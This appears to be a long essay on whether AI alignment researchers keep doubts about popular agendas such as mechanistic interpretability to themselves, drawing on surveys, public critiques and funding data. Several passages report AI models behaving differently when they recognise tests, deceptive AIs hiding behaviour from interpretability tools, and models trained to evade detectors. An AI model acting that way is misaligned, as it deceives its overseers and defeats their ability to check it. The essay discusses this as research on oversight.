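Some respondents may also misreport their own views, even on an anonymous form. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled giving his real probabilities in an earlier survey of researchers, despite feeling uneasy that they might make him or the community look weird. If others instead moved their answers towards what they thought was the normal view, their stated views would be closer to their guesses about their peers' views than their real views were, and the survey would understate any misperception. Indirect questions can reduce this problem by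 hiding each individual's answer even from the people running the survey.

### The same test in a neighbouring field

An earlier and larger survey avoided some of these problems. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software to handle human language. It targeted active researchers, defined as people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition, about 5% of the 6,323 active researchers in the field.

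Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, with no neutral option. They then estimated what percentage of the target group would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. This is clearer than asking what a community "as a whole" believes, because it specifies both the group and the quantity to estimate.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
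| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

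Respondents to a survey by Michael and colleagues greatly overestimated their peers' faith in scaling, the most talked-about approach of the time. They also underestimated how many of their peers thought that most of the field's research was of dubious value. Michael and colleagues suggest that critics may have kept their views to themselves, or that people heard the critics but thought them unrepresentative, in which case the doubt was not hidden.

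But some of these gaps may come from guesswork. Suppose the true figure is 17%, half of the respondents choose the correct band, and the other half pick a band at random. Michael and colleagues treated each band as its midpoint, so the informed half would average 10% and the random half 50%. The overall average would be 30%, which would look like a shared overestimate even though half of the respondents were guessing. Guesswork pulls every average towards 50%, and most of the errors in the table are in that direction. It also makes people look well informed when the true figure is near 50%, as it was for the question of whether language models could understand language.

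The result on explainable models is different, because the true figure was 50% and the average guess was well below it, a gap that random guessing can't produce. This makes it the survey's best candidate for unrecognised doubt about a research agenda, and explainable models are closely related to interpretability.

Even so, the real gap may be smaller than 14 points. Michael and colleagues calculated the 50% without counting people who felt too poorly informed to answer or gave no opinion for other reasons. They made up at most a fifth of respondents on any question. If a fifth abstained here, only 40% of all respondents agreed, and a guess of 36% would have been nearly right if the guesser counted abstainers. Guesses were roughly accurate on a separate statement about interpreting "black-box" models, which is closer to mechanistic interpretability.

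The sample was also skewed. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main professional association, and 73% of respondents worked or studied in universities. The largest underestimate, of support for drawing on other disciplines, would have appeared even in a sample made up entirely of industry researchers. They were less keen on the idea than university researchers, but 68% agreed with it, well above the average guess of 53%. AE Studio's respondents also underestimated support for multidisciplinary work. People in both fields may find it easy to favour more of this work in principle, and Michael and colleagues suggest that few NLP researchers may know how to get useful results from it.

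Respondents' confidence did not predict how accurate their guesses were. The 5% who felt completely confident were off by 20.9 percentage points on average, while those who felt only slightly confident were off by 18.5. Alignment researchers who feel sure they know what their colleagues think may therefore be no better informed than those who don't.

The NLP survey shows that researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views of a prominent approach, but not that alignment researchers do. Thousands of people publish in NLP, whereas alignment researchers work in a smaller community with many personal ties. That may be why AE Studio's respondents were better at predicting which agendas were popular, though they also had the easier task of ranking broad groups rather than estimating percentages.

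### The 2026 polls

Newer polls show disagreement about interpretability itself. In 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, put 14 controversial statements to 14 researchers. The researchers answered privately but agreed to be named as panel members. CaML then posted the same statements, plus one more, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers cast 1,444 votes, or about 96 per statement. Both groups answered on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

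Among forum voters, 84% agreed with the statement that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools. The panel was nearly evenly split, with an average of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought that deceptive AIs would succeed only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the AI a lot of control over training. Another expected an arms race between the AIs and the tools.

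This is a doubt about how interpretability is supposed to reduce risk, since many of its supporters hope to use it to catch deceptive systems. But a voter can agree with the statement without rejecting the agenda, because they may think that deceptive AIs will sometimes escape detection and that the tools are still worth having. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, CaML also told voters to read predictions as covering roughly the next two years unless a statement said otherwise. Some commenters found the statements too vague to answer, and one changed an answer considerably after learning what CaML had meant.

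Neither group represents alignment researchers well. Howie Lempel, a commenter on the forum, pointed out that about half of the panel worked mainly on animal welfare, the possible sentience of AI systems or the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. CaML agreed that the panel leaned that way. The forum voters were self-selected, and many may not do alignment research.

The voters and the panel differed in their own views. CaML asked neither group to guess what the other, or its own members, would say. The 84% would be the same whether the voters all knew that most of them distrusted the tools or each felt alone in it. CaML mentions that people it talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. If so, some of them must have been wrong, but their errors may have cancelled out.

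The polls offer some evidence that people will express pessimism about a line of research in public, at least on one forum. Voters in a public thread there were willing to doubt that interpretability tools would catch deceptive AIs, and only 3 of 73 agreed that work on preventing astronomical suffering from AI was on track. But clicking on a scale is easier than writing a critique under one's own name, and most voters probably didn't depend on an interpretability team for a job.

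## Have doubts about popular agendas in fact gone unsaid?

Researchers have publicly raised many doubts about popular alignment agendas since at least early 2023, under their own names and often at length. Mechanistic interpretability is the most useful case because it is popular, its critics published early, and a leading team later came to agree with much of their criticism. Published criticism can't show how many people kept doubts to themselves, but some researchers have left clues about when their own doubts began and whom they told.

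### What interpretability was supposed to achieve

Mechanistic interpretability originally aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks, using the billions of numbers that make up a network to work out the procedure it follows. One obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described his team's work as laying a foundation by tackling superposition first, and then the problem of very large models.

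From late 2023 many researchers pinned their hopes on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small extra network that rewrites the main network's activity as a mixture of a few entries from a large dictionary. If x is the list of numbers that makes up the activity at one point in the network, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction that researchers hope stands for a single concept, and each f is the strength of that concept at that moment. Training pushes the approximation towards x while keeping almost all of the f's at zero. If this worked perfectly, a researcher could read off a short list of the concepts active in a model, perhaps including "this is a test".

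### The critics of 2023

Stephen Casper began a twelve-part critique of interpretability research on 9 February 2023 with *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*. His central complaint was the gap between the amount of interpretability research and its use in engineering. If the research was meant to help make very capable systems safe, he argued, its tools should already be more helpful with real problems. Filan (2023) interviewed Casper that May and discussed a test Casper had helped design, in which experimenters plant a "Trojan horse", a hidden fault, in a network and see whether interpretability tools can find it. Because the experimenters know what they planted, they can tell when a tool has failed, whereas a plausible story about what a neuron does is hard to prove wrong.

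In August, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk, and Segerie rejected most of them. He objected that researchers mainly used interpretability to explain behaviour after the fact and rarely to predict it. He also thought it better to pursue each safety goal directly than to hope that one line of research would serve them all. He warned that successful interpretability might help companies build more powerful systems. He admitted that he had deliberately overstated some claims to start an argument.

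Richard Ngo replied that Segerie's critique of interpretability was the wrong way to reason about new science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good reason for some people to do open-ended research, but it doesn't settle how many should, and Segerie also thought that too large a share of junior researchers had gone into interpretability. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, another reply, pointed out that a critique like Segerie's has to show that interpretability would fail to make AI noticeably safer in the vast majority of plausible futures, rather than just in some.

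Neither critic was a powerful figure. Casper was a PhD student at MIT, and a later event listing for *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* gives Segerie's affiliation as CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Both thanked people they were criticising for help with their posts. Casper thanked Olah and Nanda for comments on one of his, and Segerie thanked Nanda for feedback. Criticism didn't lead to exclusion, at least for Casper. Two years later he co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a long survey of the field's unsolved problems, with Nanda and several Anthropic researchers.

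### Google DeepMind changes course

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and reported disappointing results in 2025. The team reviewed them that December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In one test, it used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity to detect something such as a harmful request. The team had expected probes built from an SAE's readable concepts to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at "unlearning", or removing knowledge from a model. They were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals that mark whether a model can recall facts about a particular person. The team concluded that this wasn't enough to justify how much the field was investing in them.

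The team also thought it had been measuring the wrong thing. Researchers had judged an SAE by how closely it approximated x with a given number of active concepts. A perfect match would be very useful but is unrealistic, and nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error helped. The team had improved its scores without learning much about whether SAEs would ever do what it wanted.

Google DeepMind therefore gave up on complete reverse engineering in favour of tasks with a practical test of success. Its main example came from Anthropic, whose alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic then subtracted a "steering vector", a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs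 did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledged that such a vector could in principle cause misbehaviour rather than uncover it, but didn't think this had happened here.

Nanda presented the same argument in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). He and his team described the older ambition as one bet among several, but wanted the next researcher entering the field to make a different bet. They also denied trying to prove themselves useful to Google, and said they had a lot of autonomy.

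### Those who kept the original aim

Within a week Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he described as his personal opinion. He argued that a scheming model and an honest one might behave identically, so developers could tell them apart only by understanding their internal workings. He also expected future systems to differ greatly from present ones, and argued that developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working.

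Gao's evidence of progress was that explanations had become much simpler. In 2022, researchers trying to explain one simple behaviour of a language model needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He conceded that the comparison is less impressive because his team had trained special models to be easy to interpret. He also wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of understanding. He thought this left plenty of room for measurable progress, though a sceptic could take it as a sign that full understanding is far away.

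A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* doubted that anyone could reach its goal. To answer a question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure that changes the answer, which means taking in more detail than a human mind can hold. Weaker explanations can also mislead, because when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which can make an important component look unimportant. Another commenter defended the ambitious version by arguing that detectors that take less work to build are limited, because developers who use a detector to correct a model may train the model to evade it.

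The disagreement was already public at the top of the industry. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written that understanding how models work seemed of "overriding importance". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disagreed and, according to Glitchwire's *Rethinking mechanistic interpretability in AI*, compared the attempt to predicting the weather by tracking every molecule of air. Meteorologists do predict the weather using coarser descriptions, so the comparison is a stronger argument against seeking complete explanations than against seeking partial ones.

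By June 2026 the pragmatic approach had critics too. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources to run and now have to outperform less demanding methods that don't look inside the model. As a result, it argues, projects survive if they score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. Three years after Casper's first post, researchers were openly attacking and defending both versions of the agenda.

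### When the doubts began

The doubts about SAEs mostly arose from new results. Nanda's team had predicted that SAE-based probes would generalise better, and changed its mind when they didn't. The team also voiced doubts before December. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda described giving up hope of full reverse engineering and called SAEs overrated.

Some of the broader doubts are older. The Google DeepMind team wrote that it had formed its views gradually "over years", and thanked Rohin Shah, a colleague, for "being right about many of these points well before we were." It also named nine people who had made the same points earlier, including Casper and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. So none of these people had hidden their doubts from the team. But part of the argument took place in what the team called long discussions with Shah, which a student reading published papers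 in 2023 had no access to. She might have thought the agenda had more support among senior researchers than it did.

Another researcher commented that they had published a similar change of mind almost a year before the team did. At the time, the researcher had struggled to make the case more concrete than a general sense that ambitious interpretability "isn't really working out". People may leave a doubt like this unsaid for a long time, even if they fear no one, because it is hard to write a convincing post about a hunch without evidence such as a negative result.

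The most direct claim that researchers withhold doubts is a comment under the same post, apparently by Hendrycks. He thanked Nanda for explaining himself and added, "Most people pivot quietly." If he is right, many researchers have lost faith in an agenda and moved on without telling their readers why. He gave no names or numbers, though, and people also change topics out of boredom or for a better job. Public signs of doubt can also be faint. As one example of his long-standing scepticism, he said he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, an omission that few readers would notice or understand.

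### Criticism of the field as a whole

Other critics have criticized several agendas at once. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI later that year, wrote that alignment was not on track. He contrasted about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, then reviewed the main agendas. Interpretability reminded him of trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing particle physics two hours before it is switched on. He expected RLHF to fail on superhuman systems because people wouldn't be able to judge their output reliably.

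He added that everyone working on RLHF acknowledged this problem. If so, RLHF was popular despite a well-known limitation, and its users were not mistaken about one another's views. He thought the most plausible plan was to improve on RLHF step by step and use AI systems to help supervise their successors, but he found it embarrassing that the field had nothing better. He was still optimistic that people could solve the problem with a much larger effort.

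*PSA*, a short forum post from 2026, claimed that almost nobody was working out how to align superintelligent AI. Its two authors, who work on AI safety but not on alignment, wrote it after a conversation with someone who assumed that a large part of the safety community was doing so. They listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, a few people at Google DeepMind, probably one new organisation and some scattered individuals. They said most other safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to contain untrustworthy systems, or work on policy.

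One commenter called this a significant overstatement and estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The lower count leaves out people who make current models more honest or study how they generalise, and the commenter expected much of that work to matter for more powerful systems. Others replied that methods that rely on a model being weak will not work on stronger ones. The authors then changed the title, which they called unnecessarily provocative, and explained that they had wanted to create "common knowledge" without judging whether the situation was good or bad.

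Their post corrects a mistake about what colleagues work on, not what they believe. Someone can overestimate the number of people working on superintelligence even if everyone describes their job honestly. But a mistake about people's work can lead to a mistake about their beliefs. A newcomer who thinks that hundreds of people are working directly on the hardest problem may also suppose that they expect to solve it.

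### Drift without concealment

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered an explanation of the field's priorities that doesn't require anyone to hide a doubt. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most safety researchers to the drunk in the joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks they choose problems they can make progress on over problems that decide whether humanity survives.

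In Wentworth's main example, two newcomers each spend a few months on a project. Alice looks for a way to elicit a model's knowledge, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets modest results, feels encouraged and keeps his funding. If this happens with hundreds of people, the field fills with researchers like Bob, whether or not their work matters. Wentworth thinks AI companies add to the effect, because a chief executive who wants to build AGI quickly will favour the safety thinker whose views are easiest to reconcile with that goal.

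He also offers a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to approach it and turns back to something easier. He thinks she usually doesn't ask whether the easier work will help, because the people around her act as though it will. *A rocket interpretability analogy* makes the related point that people copy those who are visibly doing well, and that interpretability researchers look wealthier, more confident and more numerous than people struggling with philosophy and mathematics.

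Wentworth assumed that most researchers are looking in the wrong place, and linked to other posts for the argument. Commenters disputed this. One objected that he was far too confident that debate would fail, since a researcher who abandons every idea at the first theoretical obstacle will never learn which obstacles matter. Another pointed out that the theoretical work he prefers rarely shows whether it is getting closer to something useful. Interpretability wasn't his main target. He told another researcher in the discussion that it might plausibly handle the core problems given about ten times as long as people seem to have, which makes him more hopeful about the original aim than Nanda's team now is.

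Wentworth's explanation and self-censorship predict different results from a private survey. If Bob is sincere, he will call his work promising even on an anonymous form, and most of the doubters will be people like Alice, who have already left. If researchers censor themselves, some who stayed will admit doubts on the form that they don't express at work. In AE Studio's anonymous survey, respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations, which fits Wentworth's account better. But most also thought the field was not on track to solve alignment in time, which fits poorly with a field full of researchers who, like Bob, have no doubts.

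The two explanations can also work together. If several of the people who encourage Carol are hiding doubts out of politeness, her confident work will convey their apparent agreement to the next newcomer.

### Does visible criticism refute the diagnosis?

On one reading, criticism of alignment agendas is so plentiful that silence can't be the problem. By late 2023, several cases against interpretability had been published, including Casper's and Segerie's, and interpretability researchers were arguing with the critics in the comments. If many doubters had kept quiet only because they thought they were alone, these critiques would have shown them that they weren't. Yet AE Studio's survey a few months later found that interpretability was still among the favourites, and that respondents knew it was popular.

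The other reading is that the critics people hear are unusually secure in their positions. Hendrycks runs his own organisation. Nanda leads his team, so he could change its direction and then explain the change, whereas a junior member with the same doubts would first have had to persuade him. On this view, published critiques come from the few people secure enough to write them, so we can infer little from their number about what everyone else thinks. Casper was a student, which counts against this reading, but he was promoting another approach to interpretability, so his career didn't depend on the work he criticised.

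We can't tell from the number of critiques whether doubters are few and outspoken or many and mostly quiet, because either group can produce the same number.

Colleagues can also misunderstand one another when they speak openly. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Ngo complained that most of the field had given up on fundamental progress in favour of modest improvements. Shah replied that his own faith in modest improvements was much more common among the site's readers. Ngo thought that many readers shared his doubts, and pointed out that they had upvoted his comment. Neither had a survey to cite, and they dropped the question. Shah was also "actively surprised" to learn that Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50%, because he had inferred a higher number from years of Ngo's writing. If a well-informed colleague can misread someone who publishes as much as Ngo does, researchers can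 be wrong about what their field believes even when everyone speaks openly.

Better evidence would come from people who haven't written critiques. Someone could find researchers who published interpretability papers in 2023 but had stopped working on interpretability by 2026, and ask when they began to doubt the agenda, whom they told and why they didn't publish. This would test Hendrycks's remark about quiet pivots. Asking the same questions of those who stayed would show whether students and grant recipients are less likely to publish their doubts than heads of teams with similar doubts. A large difference would support the second reading, though junior researchers may also write less because they trust their own judgement less.

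People who now think an agenda failed may wrongly remember expecting it to fail, so dated private material, such as old drafts or answers to earlier anonymous surveys, would be more reliable than their memories. It could also show whether later critics changed their minds because of the SAE experiments or already had doubts and were waiting for someone like Nanda to voice them first.

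## What does open criticism cost in a small field with few funders?

Openly criticising a popular alignment agenda takes time, and the critic could lose a grant, a job, a friend or a reputation for good judgement. There is little evidence beyond anecdotes on how often critics lose any of these. Most of the anecdotes come from effective altruism, which supplies much of the field's money, and they are more often about criticism of organisations and funders than of research agendas.

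### Who finds it hard to criticise whom

In early 2023 Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research organisation called QURI, wrote two forum posts about why effective altruists find it hard to criticise one another. He drew on his own experience, introspection, management books and complaints he had heard. He said he was exploring the problem rather than proving it was serious. One reader of a draft didn't believe the discomfort was a problem at all.

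Gooen thought criticism was easier between strangers. When GiveWell began evaluating anti-poverty charities, its staff weren't friends with the people who ran them. But many of the people who could assess an organisation working on long-term risks know its staff and go to the same conferences. He saw few public evaluations of such organisations, and the best ones he knew of mostly highlighted strengths.

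He was more positive about AI safety research, where he saw many candid discussions of strategies and research directions. The public arguments over interpretability support his view. Saying that an agenda won't work may therefore hurt a critic less than saying that a particular team is wasting its donors' money. But when only a few teams pursue an agenda, saying that it won't work almost always implies that those teams are wasting their donors' money.

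Gooen suspected that the people who could give the best criticism mostly stay quiet, and that the loudest critics have less to lose and tend to make weaker points. A member of an interpretability team, for example, may know which of the team's results are shaky but needs their colleagues' goodwill.

### A lost grant

Independent researchers, non-profits and many trainees depend on grants. They may fear that a grantmaker who reads their criticism of an agenda will turn down their next application. Employees of AI companies don't depend on grants, but they have to consider their employer's opinion.

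How much one refusal hurts depends on who else is giving. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, hosts a guide to donors called the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which includes these estimates:

| Funder | Grants in 2025 | Expected grants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
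| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounted for about 82% of these four funders' grants in 2025 and would account for about 59% in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which typically distributes $30–40 million a year from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Including this fund lowers Coefficient's share to about 76% in 2025 and 58% in 2026, and including other donors would lower it further.

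These shares are rough because many of the figures are best guesses and some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. The shares also cover all AI safety funding, including policy work and training, so Coefficient's share of alignment research alone could be higher or lower. Its $400 million for 2025 is well above the $205 million that Transformer reported for "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, so the two counts probably include different grants.

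Large organisations can spread their risk across several funders. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does alignment research, lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for 89 organisations in 2025, about 86% of it for work on AI. A person asking for a year's salary is more likely to depend on a single donor.

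Having several funders also helps less if they think alike. Suppose a critique has a 20% chance of turning each of four funders against its author. If they decide independently, the chance that all four turn against her is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If they all share one opinion, it is 20%. Gooen thought the few funders in effective altruism seemed to have highly correlated opinions. He wrote that upsetting one could feel like being shut out of nearly every senior position for life to someone who doesn't know them well. He had done funding work and knew many of the funders, but they still made him nervous.

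The most specific claims about pressure from a funder come from Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong. In a 2024 comment he wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who wouldn't say anything strange or controversial, or become its political opponents. He said it would never state these conditions, because doing so would cause a scandal, so grantees had to infer them, and those who failed to would have their funding reduced or stopped. Habryka called this partly speculation, though he was confident of the broad trend. He also had a stake, because by his own account his organisation could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Most of his complaints were about politics and public relations rather than technical disagreements.

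Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, gave the funder's side that November in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He called it "fine and normal for grantees to disagree with us" and said that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also said that most guesses he had heard about why it refused a grant were wrong.

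Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics. But his "honest best guess" was that this was much less true of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy directed. He estimated its share at 95% or more. lukeprog denied this and pointed out that Open Philanthropy also advised more than 20 other philanthropists, who made their own decisions and declined most of its recommendations. Neither gave an example of someone who had lost a grant for doubting a research agenda.

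Later in the same thread, lukeprog posted examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. Habryka questioned some of the names, and Open Philanthropy turned out never to have funded the publication two of the writers worked for. The remaining examples show that some grantees openly criticise powerful companies, but they are little evidence about whether grantees would criticise an agenda their own funder favours.

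An applicant usually can't tell whether criticism hurt her chances, because rejections are common and have many causes. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding in that area. Suppose a funder rejects 80 of every 100 applicants, but 83 of every 100 who have criticised it. All 83 rejected critics may wonder whether their criticism was the reason, though it was for only 3 of them. Comparing 100 critics with 100 other applicants wouldn't reveal the penalty either, because chance could easily produce a 3-point difference.

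An experiment could get around this by having grantmakers score invented applications that were identical except that some mentioned a critical post by the applicant. The grantmakers would have to agree to the test without knowing what it was about, because otherwise they might take care to be fair to critics.

### A lost job or collaboration

A commenter under *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a forum post from January 2023, used to think that people who feared for their careers were being irrational. The commenter had written a critique of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, and then applied to an organisation committed to it. The organisation politely rejected the application straight away because the commenter wasn't convinced of longtermism. The commenter didn't mind, but later realised that the people who worried about losing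 opportunities had been more right than they had seemed.

The organisation may have wanted staff who shared its purpose, without meaning to punish anyone for speaking. An interpretability team might likewise reasonably prefer not to hire someone who thinks its agenda is hopeless. Even then, voicing a doubt can rule out an applicant who might have stayed in the running if she had kept it to herself.

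Students, trainees and people on short contracts face this risk most often because they apply for jobs most often. An employer with fifty good applicants loses little by passing over one who has written something awkward, and can do so without hostility.

The evidence that people fear for their careers is stronger than the evidence that this fear is justified. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* describes an essay that warned effective altruists about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX later collapsed. The essay's author used a pseudonym for fear of career repercussions. A related comment that gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried drew heavy downvotes and was eventually deleted. The downvotes were a real but small penalty for a warning that soon proved correct.

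The best-documented case in alignment research suggests that open criticism doesn't always harm the critic, since Casper later wrote a paper with people he had criticised. However, we can't infer from one successful critic what happens to the others.

### Damaged friendships

Criticising a research agenda can end a friendship, even for a researcher with a permanent job and no need for grants. Some colleagues in the field live together or are married, so critics may often see the people they criticise outside work. Funders and research organisations also have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. A critic of Anthropic's research might reasonably worry that the criticism will also offend a funder, whether or not it does.

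Criticising others can be painful even when nothing bad follows. A philosopher who had often criticised other effective altruists commented under Gooen's post that he might seem to enjoy disagreement but consistently found it stressful. He also said he knew many people who didn't find longtermism very plausible but had decided, rationally in his view, that it wasn't smart to say so.

In 2024 someone wrote on LessWrong that Open Philanthropy couldn't be trusted on AI safety, then stayed off the site for three days, fearing that readers would be angry. The writer had suspected that many people agreed but were too afraid to say so. The reception seems to have been much friendlier than the writer expected. Several commenters agreed, and Habryka's criticism in the same discussion went further than the post.

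In the earlier of his two posts, Gooen suggests that silence can damage relationships too. If people can tell that a colleague thinks badly of them but not why, they tend to invent explanations, and these are often worse than the truth. He had heard people around effective altruism say that funders disliked them for not attending the right parties or for having criticised the funders. Someone who avoids her friends in interpretability because she doubts their work may hurt them more than if she explained her doubts.

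### The hours

Writing a critique takes working time, whether or not anyone resents it. Gooen described how Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's grants for criminal justice reform went through several rounds of revision, mostly to make it polite while keeping it informative. Careful wording also takes longer to read. A critic who adds every qualification needed to avoid offence may end up with a post so long and dry that almost nobody finishes it.

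Open criticism takes more work for outsiders, who need to learn the community's vocabulary, what it takes for granted and what will make them seem credible. A machine learning professor might need an afternoon to explain a doubt about RLHF to colleagues at her university, but weeks to write a version that LessWrong readers would take seriously. A commenter under *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* complained that the forum's academic tone makes posting seem weightier than it should, and thought the community was missing useful criticisms from people writing in a second language.

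The hours spent writing criticism may also achieve very little. Another of Gooen's commenters argued that AI safety researchers barely engage even with well-written criticism. His example was a recent series of posts on deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might only pretend to share its developers' goals. He considered their author well qualified, but found at most one or two comments that addressed the substance. Critics sometimes do better, though. Segerie's critique of interpretability drew long replies that same year.

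The time needed to write a criticism can keep researchers quiet even when they aren't afraid. A researcher who has lost faith in an agenda may prefer to spend a month on something she believes in.

### A reputation for poor judgement

A critic who turns out to be wrong may look more foolish than a mistaken supporter. If 50 people work on an agenda and it fails, each can say that the other 49 thought it promising too. Someone who attacked an agenda just before it succeeded can't point to others who made the same mistake.

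Some of this penalty is legitimate. Funders and employers have to judge how well people think, and a public critique gives them evidence. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* concedes that a funder could reasonably turn down someone whose mistaken criticism revealed a serious failure of reasoning. But the post suggests that most well-meaning critics who fear this have impostor syndrome. Junior researchers bear more of the risk because people who have read only one thing by a newcomer will give it a lot of weight.

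People who criticise repeatedly can get a reputation for being difficult. In the LessWrong discussion about Open Philanthropy, one participant said that the few people who keep raising concerns about powerful organisations do thankless work, because others criticise them for being too combative. Several other participants said they respected those people for it. Frequent critics may therefore lose standing with some colleagues and gain it with others, and nobody has measured the net effect.

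It is also hard to tell from outside whether someone has softened a view to protect a reputation, because real uncertainty can lead to the same cautious wording. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog) recounts that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suspects effective altruists speak cautiously about the danger of superintelligent AI largely because of what people can say "in polite company". Muehlhauser thinks instead that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody understands yet.

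### Are people too afraid?

*Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, written by someone who worked on LessWrong, argues that critics overestimate both the chance of a penalty and its size. The post lists eight possible outcomes, depending on whether a critic publishes, whether the criticism is accurate and whether the funder then pays. Critics fear the two in which they publish and get no money. But funders also refuse people who stay quiet, so a refusal counts against speaking only to the extent that speaking made it more likely.

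The author argues that people should speak up even if the penalty is real. If a funder does punish accurate criticism, others can respond only if they have seen both the criticism and the refusal to fund. Good projects tend to appeal to several funders, so a few suspicious refusals would be enough to reveal a pattern. The author also says the community should support people who are penalized for rigorous criticism, but doesn't say exactly how.

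A philosopher who writes a blog called *Ineffective Altruism* commented under Gooen's post that effective altruists regularly invited him to speak at their events because of his criticism, and that many of them read his posts in full. He had found them more open to critics than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones. But he also said that he had sometimes been frightened, that he had to adjust how he spoke to get a hearing, and that other critics might fare differently. He had an academic career outside the movement.

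*Speak the truth* was also written by someone with a fallback. If every funder and employer in the field turned hostile, the author could go back to ordinary software engineering. The post acknowledges that many people don't have that option.

A fallback can matter more than the odds. A critic's expected cost is

time to write + chance of being shut out × loss if shut out

Suppose a critique takes two weeks to write, and a researcher who depends on the field would lose the equivalent of five years' work if it shut her out. Gooen used 3% as a rough chance that an honest critique would cause resentment at work. If the researcher uses the same figure for her chance of being shut out, her expected loss is about 10 weeks, including the writing time. If the true chance is only 1%, her expected loss is just under 5 weeks, about half her estimate. If publishing is worth six weeks' work to her, the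 mistake keeps her quiet when she should speak. If it is worth three, she should stay quiet even if she knows the true odds, although 99 out of 100 people in her position would not be shut out.

If she had a fallback, being shut out would set her back only six months. At a 1% chance of being shut out, her expected loss falls to less than two and a half weeks, so she should publish even if doing so is worth only three weeks to her. She may still hesitate, because many people dislike a small chance of disaster more than the expected loss would justify. The calculation also counts only what publishing is worth to her, while most of the benefit of a good critique goes to others, who can drop a weak project or improve it. A critique can therefore go unpublished even when its benefit to the whole field exceeds her expected loss.

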